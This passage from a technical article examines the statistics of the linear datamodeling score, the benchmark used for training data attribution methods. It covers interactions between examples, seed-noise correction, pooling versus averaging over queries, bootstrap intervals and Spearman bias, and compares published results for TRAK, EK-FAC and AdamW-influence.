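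Cov(Σxᵢzᵢ, Σyᵢzᵢ) = α(1 − α) · n/(n − 1) · Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)

The two variances have the same form. When the covariance is divided by the standard deviations, the factor in front cancels, and the result is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

This is the Pearson correlation between estimated and true influence across single examples. Over all 20 subsets of three points in the illustration above, the Pearson correlation would be 0.81, exactly the same as in the pointwise comparison.

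The result carries over approximately to the Spearman version that papers report. Vary and colleagues found that predictions and outputs were close to jointly normal, and across 220 settings the two versions differed by at most about 0.02. The approximation fails if one example dominates, because the outputs then form two clusters, one for subsets with the example and one for subsets without it. A method that scored only this example would have a Pearson correlation near 1 but a Spearman correlation of 0.87, because it would rank all subsets within a cluster as tied.

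The derivation also explains why subset comparisons need so few retrainings. The variance of the outputs across subsets is α(1 − α) · n times the variance of the single-example effects. For subsets containing half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this factor is 12,500. Vary and colleagues estimated a median noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 for such subsets. If effects were additive and the seed noise were the same for single deletions, the ratio for single deletions would be about 43,000.

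### A few strong effects or many weak ones

Because the formula multiplies deviations from the mean, an example whose effect is ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. Suppose the effects average to zero and a method is exactly right about some examples and gives zero to the rest. Then

r = √(share of the total squared influence that those examples hold)

For instance, a training set might have 10,000 examples, of which 50 have an effect of +1 and 50 have an effect of −1. The other 9,900 have weak effects that average to zero. If the standard deviation of these weak effects is 0.01, they account for about 1% of the total squared influence, and if it is 0.1, they account for about half. The table compares three methods, and its last column gives the pointwise Spearman correlation with a noise-free reference.

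| What the method scores correctly (zero for the rest) | r across subsets, weak effects 0.01 | r across subsets, weak effects 0.1 | Pointwise Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 strong examples | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 50 of the strong examples, half of them positive | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| All 9,900 weak examples | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.985 |

The method that finds all the strong examples has sums that predict the retrained outputs almost perfectly, but its pointwise correlation is only 0.17 because it ties 99% of the examples. The method that misses every strong example gets nearly the highest possible pointwise correlation, but its sums hardly predict the retrained outputs at all if the weak effects are small enough.

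This weighting is an advantage of the LDS for anyone who wants to find the most influential examples. But a reader can't tell from an LDS of 0.7 alone whether a method finds every strong example, half of them or none, because any of the three methods could get that score, depending on how strong the weak effects are.

Real datasets probably lie between the two columns. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that for about half of CIFAR-10's test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make the models misclassify the test image. Small groups can have large effects, but this estimate doesn't establish how much of the squared influence comes from them.

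Like any rank correlation, the LDS does not depend on the scale of the scores. It also does not change when a constant is added to every score, because all subsets contain the same number of examples and every sum changes by the same amount. If each example were instead included in a subset independently, subset sizes would vary, and a constant error in the scores would lower the LDS.

### Joint effects

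The derivation assumed that effects add up. If they don't, an example's influence depends on which other examples are present, and the yᵢ in the formula becomes an average: the mean output of models trained with example i minus the mean output of models trained without it. The Pearson version of the LDS then splits into three factors:

LDS = r(x, y) · √A · 1/√(1 + λ/R)

A is the share of the variation in expected outputs that the best possible sum of scores could explain, and the last factor accounts for the attenuation from seed noise when each subset is retrained R times. A low LDS can therefore mean that the scores are inaccurate, that the examples interact or that the reference is noisy. With A = 0.36 and no noise, even perfect estimates of the average influences would give an LDS of only 0.60.

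*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. There are four groups of training data, and a model succeeds only if its training set contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, all four groups have the same Shapley value, which is a group's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the groups. The six subsets that contain two groups therefore have the same sum of scores, but four of the models trained on them succeed and two fail. Because these sums are the predictions and they are constant, the LDS is undefined even though the scores are exact.

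Any set of unequal scores would have a correlation of zero with the outcomes, because no group has an average effect at this subset size. Group 1 appears in three of the six subsets, and two of those three models succeed, as do two of the three models trained without it. The same is true of every other group.

Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all have this limitation when someone adds up their scores to predict the effect of a subset. Heidari and colleagues propose a model that predicts the outcome for each subset directly. In one version, the prediction is a sum of a few products:

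prediction = Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼzⱼ)

Each product r has one factor for every group j, and zⱼ is 1 if group j is present. If a factor is zero when its group is absent, the product is zero too, so a single product can represent a skill that needs several groups together. With 24 groups and four products, the model has 192 parameters, whereas a table of all subsets would have about 16.8 million entries.

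They tested it on arithmetic questions that require a small language model to chain three operations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Some groups of training data taught the same operation and could replace one another, while groups that taught different operations were useful only in combination. For a version with eight groups, Heidari and colleagues compared each fitted model's direct predictions with the sums of its Shapley values:

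| Fitted model | LDS of the summed scores | Spearman of the direct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Polynomial with interactions of up to three groups | 0.381 | 0.735 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Tensor train, another version of the new model | 0.358 | 0.697 |

The nonlinear models predicted the outcomes fairly well, but most of their advantage disappeared when they were reduced to one score per group. The tensor model was not the best here, but it did better with 24 groups, where its normalised squared error was 0.071 after 1,024 observed subsets, compared with 0.257 for kernel regression and 0.669 for the linear model. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

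Heidari and colleagues designed this task to contain strong interactions, so it is weak evidence of how common they are. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on facts about sport and music, the linear model explained 58% of the variation in outcomes on unseen subsets, and a single tensor model explained 67%. A model with pairwise interactions did slightly worse than the linear one. Additive scores captured most of what any of the single models could predict. These tests also used few groups. Linear predictions worked well in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, which used tens of thousands of separate examples.

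### How the subset fraction changes the reference

If effects were additive, the subset fraction α would not affect a noise-free LDS, because it cancels in the derivation. When examples interact, α changes the influences themselves. Two kinds of pairs in a large training set illustrate this. An interchangeable pair raises the output by 1 if at least one of its examples is present, and a complementary pair raises it by 1 only if both are. The next table gives the average effect of each member, and how well the best additive scores could predict outputs that depended only on interchangeable pairs.

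| Subset fraction α | Effect of an interchangeable example | Effect of a complementary example | Highest r for interchangeable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |

An interchangeable example matters only in the subsets that lack its partner, a share 1 − α, while a complementary example matters only in the subsets that contain its partner, a share α. The order of the two kinds therefore reverses at α = 0.5, and a method with a perfect ranking for one subset fraction would have the wrong ranking for another.

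The subset comparison also has an advantage over LOO retraining here. K and Søgaard's two neighbouring points, each with a LOO effect near zero, belong in the bottom row of the table. With random halves, both points are missing from a quarter of the subsets, so each is credited with half of their joint effect. Random halves work less well for larger sets of duplicates. If ten examples are interchangeable, at least one is present in 99.9% of random halves, and each has an average effect of only 0.002. With α = 0.1, the average effect would be 0.39.

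The few published comparisons have mixed results. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores from models trained on half the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10, then evaluated them on retrained models with α = 0.5 and α = 0.75. Queries with a high LDS at one fraction usually had a high LDS at the other. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which attributes the behavior of image generators to the people who contributed training images, reports larger changes for some simple baselines. On Post-Impressionist paintings, the LDS of a baseline that used the average aesthetic score of a contributor's images fell from 0.15 at α = 0.25 to 0.03 at α = 0.75. With the maximum score instead of the average, it fell from 0.09 to −0.09. Both baselines are weak predictors, so these changes don't show how much a good method would vary.

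Ilyas and colleagues trained models on 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of CIFAR-10 and found that each fraction was better for predicting some kinds of removals and worse for others. Datamodels fitted on random halves still predicted the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 selected images from the full training set. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98, although this figure is again pooled, here across all the removals and test images.

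For someone who plans to delete a small part of a dataset, the subsets would ideally keep a fraction α of the data close to 1, so that the retrained models resemble the one in use. But the data's contribution to the variance is proportional to α(1 − α), so at α = 0.95 it is only about a fifth of its value at 0.5, and the evaluator needs more seeds. Random halves give the strongest signal if effects are additive, so they are a sensible default for comparing methods, but not necessarily for predicting the effects of small deletions.

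### Scores of current methods

The 2023 results in *TRAK* are still a common point of comparison. The number in brackets is how many trained models each method used to compute its scores.

| Method | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | BERT on QNLI | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.271 (20) | 0.416 (10) | 0.188 (100) |
| Datamodels | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.145 (30,000) |
| TracIn | 0.056 (20) | 0.077 (1) | 0.008 (1) |
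| Influence functions | 0.037 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

Datamodels can score higher than TRAK if they use enough models. Park and colleagues computed influence functions only for the last layer, because using more layers had made the calculation fail or run out of memory. The low scores for influence functions are therefore not a fair measure of the approach.

EK-FAC extends influence functions beyond the last layer. In November 2026, Vary and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, averaging scores over ten models and outputs over five seeds. An earlier report on the same setup found 0.468. EK-FAC is probably partly right about many examples, but if the effects were additive and the reference noise-free, a method could also reach 0.464 by giving exact scores to examples that account for a little over a fifth of the squared influence and zero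 to the rest.

EK-FAC's score of 0.464 doesn't show that it is better than TRAK, because TRAK's 0.416 comes from a different model, dataset and output. A valid comparison would run both methods on the same retrained models. The difference between TRAK's scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI is also hard to interpret, because seed noise is much stronger relative to the effect of the data on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI.

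Two newer methods, SOURCE and MAGIC, follow the training process more closely. SOURCE approximates it by dividing it into a few segments, and MAGIC differentiates through the training run. As with unrolled differentiation, their LDS can be higher if the reference shares seeds with the run they analyse.

The LDS also depends on how many models are used to compute the scores. On the cat and dog images, TRAK had an LDS of 0.096 with one model and 0.203 with five. If one method's scores were averaged over many models and another's came from a single model, the comparison would partly measure the benefit of averaging.

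A method's settings can affect the LDS as much as the choice of method does. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of several methods and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models each time. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping term from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. They also explained why storing more detailed gradients eventually lowered the score in *TRAK*. More detail raised the score when they increased the damping to match.

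The best settings differed between datasets, so an evaluator who keeps a method's default settings may underrate it. Tuning on the retrained models that later provide the reference has the opposite effect, because it favors settings that happen to fit those models. Park and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 by tuning TRAK only on the models that had produced its scores. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) separated the queries instead, learning its weights on 523 text sequences and computing the LDS on 487 others. Wang and colleagues propose choosing the damping without retraining. They compute an indicator between 0 and 1 from the original model's gradients and select the damping that brings it closest to 0.5. In their tests, the resulting LDS was much better than with no damping and often close to the best value they found.

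## Averaging over queries and estimating the score from few retrainings

TRAK's LDS of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 summarizes results from 2,000 queries and 500 retrained models in one number. How much we can learn from it depends on how the evaluator combined the queries and how much error remains after 500 retrainings.

### Pooling and averaging

An evaluator can compute a correlation for each query and average the results, as the LDS does, or pool the pairs of values from all queries and compute a single correlation. The two methods can give very different results.

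The next table is an illustration with three queries and four training examples per query. The values are influences in thousandths of a unit of loss.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 21, 22, 23, 24 |
| Estimate | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 12, 14, 11, 13 | 22, 24, 21, 23 |
| Spearman's ρ within the query | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method's order within each query has no relation to the reference, so the average ρ is 0. But the pooled Spearman correlation over all 12 pairs is 0.90, and the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.98. Both are high only because the method gets the general level of each query right. If it had ranked the four examples in the reverse of the reference order for every query, the pooled ρ would still be 0.79. With many training examples and Q queries whose values don't overlap, random order within each query gives a pooled ρ of 1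 − 1/Q², or 0.99 for ten queries.

Pooling can also give a good method a low score. Suppose the order within each query is perfect, but the method swaps the values of Query 1 and Query 3. The average ρ is then 1, and the pooled ρ is −0.79.

Queries often differ in level in subset comparisons, which is why the pooled correlation of 0.99 for datamodels was hard to interpret. In pointwise comparisons, levels differ if nearly every training example helps some queries a little and others not at all. If every query's influences are spread symmetrically around zero, pooling does not create a spurious correlation, but the queries with the largest effects dominate the pooled correlation.

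This problem also arises in studies that measure the same people several times. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, warn that an ordinary correlation over such data can be misleading, because the pattern between people may differ from the pattern within each person. Their alternative estimates the within-person association that the people share.

Machine translation provides a real example, since researchers there test automatic quality metrics against human ratings of many systems' translations of the same source texts. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) included two deliberately useless metrics in an English–German comparison. One used only the source text and the other only a reference translation, so each gave the same score to every system's translation of a text. Their pooled Pearson correlations with the human ratings were 0.262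 and 0.246, which ranked them 13th and 15th of 26 metrics, ahead of widely used ones such as BLEU and BERTScore. When Dilanni and Deutsch computed the correlation separately for each source text and averaged the results, both correlations were 0.000.

According to *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), the field's main annual competition traditionally averaged over source texts, pooled them in 2021, and reported both versions in 2022.

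One weakness of averaging is that every query counts equally. Suppose a method has a ρ of 0.60 on half of the queries and near zero on the other half, where the reference is almost pure noise. Its average is about 0.30, the same as for a method with a ρ of 0.30 on every query.

As a compromise, Dilanni and Deutsch pool the differences between scores for the same source text over all texts and compute one Pearson correlation. For influence scores, this amounts to subtracting each query's mean from both columns before pooling, if every query has the same number of rows. The useless metrics again score 0.000, and texts on which the translations differ a lot count more than texts on which they are nearly equal. However, a single extreme value can change the result a great deal. Because the influences of language models are heavy-tailed, a few queries could determine the coefficient. Averaging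 ρ over queries is therefore the safer default, as long as the evaluator also checks how ρ varies between queries.

### AdamW-influence and SGD-influence

Even an average over queries can mix different kinds of rows within each query. For example, readers can't tell from the headline figure of a May 2026 comparison what it combines.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow the training run step by step in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* For their reference, they remove an example from one update step, replay the rest of the run unchanged, and record the change in the query's loss. The starting parameters and the batches stay fixed, so the reference contains little seed noise.

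An existing method, SGD-influence, assumes that the model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each step moves the parameters against the gradient of the batch. Most current models are trained with AdamW, which keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, and uses the second to scale the step for each parameter. Removing an example therefore changes both averages as well as the parameters, and the changed averages affect later steps. The new method, AdamW-influence, tracks all three changes, which takes about three times as much computation and working memory as SGD-influence.

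The next table gives the Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates in the paper's main comparison.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
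| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence was better than SGD-influence in every setting. When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST models with plain gradient descent instead, SGD-influence was better by similar margins, so the advantage comes from matching the formula to the optimizer. The paper's relative improvements are less informative than the correlations. The largest improvement, 500%, is a rise from 0.015 to 0.090, and both values are close to zero.

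According to the paper's appendix, the 0.734 for GPT-2 is an average over 256 queries. Deng and colleagues picked 50 training examples at random and computed Spearman's ρ across them separately for each query. For MNIST, they used 200 examples and 500 queries. The appendix is less clear about Llama, since it gives the number of test samples as both 100 and 256.

However, the 50 examples come from different training steps. If removals at some steps tend to raise the loss more than removals at others, part of a method's correlation can come from differences in its scores between steps, just as part can come from differences between queries in a pooled comparison. To separate this from how well the method ranks examples within a step, one has to correlate scores and effects among examples from the same step.

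Deng and colleagues did this for the two MNIST networks. The correlation within a step was highest at low learning rates and rose towards the end of training. For the last few steps it was nearly perfect at all three learning rates, including 0.001, where the overall correlation for the multilayer perceptron was only 0.205. So AdamW-influence ranked the examples in late batches well and those in early batches badly, because its approximation errors build up over the steps that follow a removal. The GPT-2 correlation of 0.734 is not broken down by step, so we can't tell how much of it comes from differences between steps.

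The correlation of 0.734 also comes from a short run on 512 blocks of 128 tokens. With 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens and the same learning rate, it fell to 0.327, compared with 0.158 for SGD-influence.

### Sampling error for one query

If a method's scores are unrelated to the true effects of removing examples, Spearman's ρ between them still varies around zero by chance, with variance 1/(n − 1) for n examples. This is a classical result, which *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) obtains as a special case of a more general formula. If an evaluator retrains without each of 40 examples in turn, the standard error is 1/√39, or 0.16, so about one useless method in 20 would get a correlation above 0.31 or below −0.31. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 401 examples.

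When the correlation is not zero, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

tanh( artanh(ρ) ± 1.96 · √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)) )

The function artanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1, and tanh shrinks it back, which keeps the interval inside the possible range. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives this formula and cites simulations in which it was fairly accurate. For a ρ of 0.50 on 40 examples, the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.71.

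Using Pearson's r instead would not reliably help. In *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) found that Spearman's coefficient varies more from sample to sample than Pearson's when the data are normal, but less when the tails are heavy. In their heavy-tailed data, choosing Spearman could lower the coefficient's standard deviation by about 20%.

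The interval assumes that the evaluator drew the examples independently from the population of interest. If the evaluator instead chose the 40 top-scored examples, the interval applies at best to other top-scored examples.

### Why more queries may not help much

If the errors for different queries were independent, averaging over Q queries would divide the standard error by √Q. With 100 subsets and no association, the standard error for one query is about 0.10, so the standard error of an average over 2,000 queries would be 0.002.

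All queries share the same retrained models. If a random subset contains many pictures of dogs, the outputs on all dog queries rise together, and so do the predicted sums. A training run that goes unusually well because of its seed also affects many queries at once. In the pointwise layout, each leave-one-out model supplies one reference value for every query.

Let v be the variance of the error for one query and c the average correlation between the errors for two queries. The variance of the average is then

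v · (1/Q + (1 − 1/Q) · c)

The first term shrinks as queries are added, but the second approaches v · c. When predictions and outputs are unrelated, the correlation between the errors for two queries is roughly the correlation between their predicted sums times the correlation between their outputs. If each is 0.1, c is 0.01, and the standard error for 2,000 queries is 0.010 rather than the 0.002 it would be with uncorrelated errors. If the queries are all similar and each correlation is 0.5, c is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.05, about what four independent queries would give.

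### Resampling queries and subsets

An evaluator can measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the existing one and recomputing the result each time. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes a version for tables with two sources of chance, there the summarization systems and the documents they summarize. For the LDS, the rows are subsets and the columns are queries:

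1. Put the retrained outputs in one table and the summed scores in another, with the same rows and columns.
2. Draw M of the M rows with replacement, keeping all the values in a row together.
3. Draw Q of the Q columns with replacement, using the same drawn rows and columns for both tables.
4. Compute ρ for each drawn column and average.
5. Repeat this a thousand times or more and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

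Keeping each row together preserves the dependence between queries. The evaluator can skip one of the two draws, which changes what the interval means.

| What the evaluator resamples | What stays fixed | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The retrained models | New queries, tested on the same models |
| Subsets | The queries | The same queries, tested on models from new subsets |
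| Both | Neither | New queries and new subsets |

Papers that resample only queries tend to get narrow intervals because they leave out the random variation from drawing the subsets, which more queries cannot remove. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), a follow-up on summarization, shows a similar limit. Scoring the systems on many more documents narrowed the intervals by 14% and 12% in two comparisons when the researchers resampled both systems and documents, but by only 1% and 6% when they resampled systems alone.

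For the pointwise layout, the rows are the removed training examples. In both layouts, drawing a row twice creates tied ranks, which disturbs Spearman's ρ when there are few rows. A jackknife avoids this by leaving rows out instead of repeating them. Vary and colleagues, for one of their checks, split the subsets into 20 random groups and recomputed the result 20 times, each time without one group. With G groups, results θ₁ to θ_G and their mean θ̄, the standard error is

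√( ((G − 1)/G) · Σ(θ_g − θ̄)² )

Resampling rows misses some sources of randomness. If all subsets use the same few seeds, as in the GPT-2 collection of Vary and colleagues, a peculiarity of one seed can affect every row. An interval from resampled subsets is then a poor guide to the score that other seeds would have given.

### Comparing two methods

When two methods are tested on the same retrained models, a noisy output or an unrepresentative subset tends to raise or lower both scores together. The difference between the scores is therefore often much more certain than either score.

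Suppose two methods have an LDS of 0.42 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their separate 95% intervals overlap almost entirely. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.02² + 0.02² − 2 · 0.9 · 0.02 · 0.02 ) = 0.009

and the gap of 0.02 is more than twice that. If each method had its own retrained models, the standard error would be 0.028, and the gap would be well within the noise.

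To use this advantage, the evaluator computes both scores on the same drawn rows and columns in every bootstrap round and stores the difference. The interval for the difference shows whether one method is reliably better on this kind of query. Subtracting scores from two papers with different retrained models loses the advantage, even if both papers used the same dataset and number of seeds.

### Three sources of error in the LDS

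Intervals show how much a score would vary if someone repeated the evaluation, but they don't show whether it is too low on average. Vary and colleagues identified three reasons why an LDS usually is:

- The retrained outputs contain seed noise.
- The method's own scores contain noise, for example from the seed of the model it analyses or from random projections.
- Spearman's ρ is biased when the number of subsets is small.

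The effect of seed noise follows the attenuation formula from the discussion of noisy references, in which a correlation shrinks by a factor of 1/√(1 + λ/R) with R seeds per subset. Using the estimates of λ from Vary and colleagues, which are medians over queries, the factors are:

| Model and data | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
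| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With the usual five seeds, a method whose noise-free LDS on CIFAR-10 is 0.40 would score about 0.31.

These factors help explain TRAK's results from 2023, which also used five models per subset. Correcting its score of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 gives about 0.35, while its score of 0.416 on QNLI rises only to about 0.42. About half the gap between the two datasets may therefore come from seed noise. The correction is approximate because it applies one median λ to every query.

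Noise can even reverse the order of two methods tested on the same models. Suppose half of the queries have a λ of 0.2 and the other half a λ of 20. Method A has noise-free correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 on the two halves, and method B has 0.35 and 0.50, so B has the higher average, 0.425 against 0.40. With five seeds, A averages 0.31 and B only 0.28, because noise lowers the correlations much more on the second half, where B is better. A paired comparison would give high confidence in this wrong order.

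### Correcting for seed noise

The algorithm of Vary and colleagues measures the noise and subtracts it. For each query:

1. Train at least two models with different seeds on every subset.
2. Average the outputs for each subset, and compute the variance of the outputs between seeds.
3. Average these variances over the subsets. This estimates the noise variance of a single retraining.
4. Compute the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets, and subtract the noise variance divided by R. What remains estimates the variance due to the data.
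5. Divide the covariance between summed scores and averaged outputs by the square root of this variance times the variance of the summed scores.

The covariance needs no correction because independent seed noise is uncorrelated with the summed scores. Suppose the summed scores have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.40 with the averaged outputs. Suppose also that each subset has two seeds, the noise variance is 3.43 per seed, and the averaged outputs have a variance of 2.715. The ordinary Pearson correlation is 0.40/√2.715, or 0.24. Subtracting 3.43/2 from the output variance leaves 1, so the corrected correlation is 0.40.

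If the corrected variance is zero or negative, the basic algorithm returns zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues instead kept the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance. This prevents extreme results but leaves some shrinkage when λ/R is above 3, which with two seeds means any query with λ above 6.

Ilyas and colleagues had dealt with the same noise differently, by comparing the squared error of their datamodels with that of an ideal predictor that knows the expected output for every subset. Seed noise alone keeps the ideal predictor's error above zero, so only the datamodels' error beyond that level was avoidable.

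### More seeds or more subsets

If an evaluator has a fixed number of retrainings, N = M · R, and simply averages over seeds, using more seeds reduces the shrinkage but leaves fewer subsets, which increases the sampling error. The next table shows this for a single query with a noise-free Pearson correlation of 0.40, a λ of 3.43 and 500 retrainings. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines shrinkage and sampling error.

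| Seeds per subset | Subsets | Expected result | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2, with the correction | 250 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Five seeds are the best of the three uncorrected choices here. Averaging over queries can change which choice is best, because it reduces the sampling error but not the shrinkage. If averaging cut the standard errors to a quarter, the typical error would be 0.09 with five seeds, 0.05 with 20, and 0.03 with two seeds and the correction.

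Vary and colleagues proved general bounds on these errors. Without the correction, the typical error is at most a constant times

√(R/N) + λ/R

Without the correction, choosing R in proportion to λ^(2/3) · N^(1/3) balances the two terms. The bound then falls as N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many retrainings. With the correction, R can stay at two and the bound falls as N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many.

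In their tests, the uncorrected scores stopped improving at about the levels the attenuation formula predicts, while the corrected scores kept improving with more retrainings. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds.

The paper's reported saving of two to five times applies to a different target, the score obtained from five seeds. Published scores usually come from five seeds, so a new score is comparable with them only if it includes the same shrinkage. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise-free correlation and λ from two seeds per subset, then multiplied the correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/5) to reconstruct the five-seed score. This required 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings than training five models per subset, with a typical error of about 0.01. The estimates and references used different seeds but the same collection of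 300 or 400 subsets, so the error does not include random variation from choosing that collection.

### Converting Pearson to Spearman

The noise correction works on variances and covariances, so it gives a Pearson correlation. There is no equally simple way to subtract noise from ranks. To get back to the usual Spearman version of the LDS, Vary and colleagues assume that the summed scores and the expected outputs follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. Then

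ρ = (6/π) · arcsin(r/2)

For normal data, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48. According to de Winter and colleagues, the two never differ by more than 0.018 for such data, and the gap is largest at a Pearson correlation of 0.594.

The assumption fails when one example dominates, but in the 220 settings that Vary and colleagues compared, the average gap between Pearson and Spearman stayed within 0.006 of what normal data would give. Some distributions were not normal. With averaging over more seeds, the departures from normality shrank on CIFAR-10 but grew on WikiText-2, probably because seed noise had been hiding the less regular effect of the data. These departures matter because the conversion applies to the noise-free outputs, which nobody observes directly. When Vary and colleagues checked the reconstructed scores, however, the additional error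 was at most 0.004.

Evaluators should not use the conversion for pointwise comparisons without checking it, because a large bulk can drive Pearson and Spearman far apart.

### Forecasting the score of an ensemble

TRAK's LDS on the cat and dog images roughly doubled when Park and colleagues used five models instead of one to compute its scores. Using an ensemble of models helps because noise in a method's scores shrinks the correlation in the same way as noise in the reference. Let κ be the variance of the summed scores due to the method's own noise, divided by their variance due to the data. From the LDS with K models, the forecast for E models is

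LDS with E models ≈ LDS with K models · √( (1 + κ/K) / (1 + κ/E) )

This holds for the noise-corrected Pearson version, which one then converts to Spearman. To estimate κ, Vary and colleagues compute the summed scores separately for each model. The difference between two models' sums contains only noise, and half its variance across subsets estimates the noise variance. If κ is 1, a correlation of 0.30 with two models should rise to 0.35 with ten, and could not exceed 0.37 with any number of models.

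Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was the version of TRAK that uses a single model per set of scores, which was so noisy on CIFAR-10 that the forecast needed five models. An evaluator can use these forecasts to compare two methods at the same ensemble size, or to decide whether more models are worth training. The forecast describes a typical ensemble, so a particular set of ten models may do somewhat better or worse.

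### The bias from few subsets

Spearman's ρ from a small number of subsets is also too low on average, even without noise, because of how ranks are defined. Counting from the smallest, the rank of a subset's predicted sum is one plus the number of other subsets with a smaller predicted sum, and the rank of its output is one plus the number with a smaller output. The product of the two ranks therefore includes terms that compare the subset with two others, one on predicted sum and the other on output.

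In M − 1 of these pairs, both comparisons involve the same other subset. They test whether two subsets have the same order in both columns, which is what Kendall's τ measures. The probability that a given subset is higher in both columns than another is (1 + τ)/4. The remaining (M − 1)(M − 2) pairs involve two different subsets, and each has an expected value of (ρ + 3)/12, where ρ is the Spearman correlation over the whole population of subsets. Adding everything up, the expected product of the two ranks is

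M + (M − 1)(1 + τ)/4 + (M − 1)(M − 2)(ρ + 3)/12

Putting this into Spearman's formula gives the expected sample value:

E[sample ρ] = ((M − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1)

The sample coefficient is therefore a mixture of ρ and τ, in which τ has a weight of 3/(M + 1). Subtracting ρ gives the bias:

bias = 3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

For normal data with a positive correlation, τ is smaller than ρ, so the bias is negative. With a Pearson correlation of 0.50, ρ is 0.483 and τ is 0.333:

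| Subsets | Bias |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.090 |
| 10 | −0.041 |
| 30 | −0.014 |
| 100 | −0.004 |

For one query, this bias is tiny compared with the sampling error, but averaging over queries reduces only the sampling error. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Vary and colleagues, which averaged over 2,000 queries, the bias was the larger part of the error.

Solving the equation for ρ, and replacing the expected values with the sample ones, gives an unbiased estimate that goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding:

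unbiased ρ = ((M + 1) · sample ρ − 3 · sample τ) / (M − 2)

Here τ is tau-a, and neither column may contain ties. The six subsets in the worked example of the LDS had a ρ of 0.71. Three of their 15 pairs are discordant, so τ is 0.60. If the subsets had been a random draw, the corrected value would be (7 · 0.714 − 1.8)/4 = 0.80. With so few subsets, the corrected value for a single query can exceed 1, so the formula is most useful for averages over many queries.

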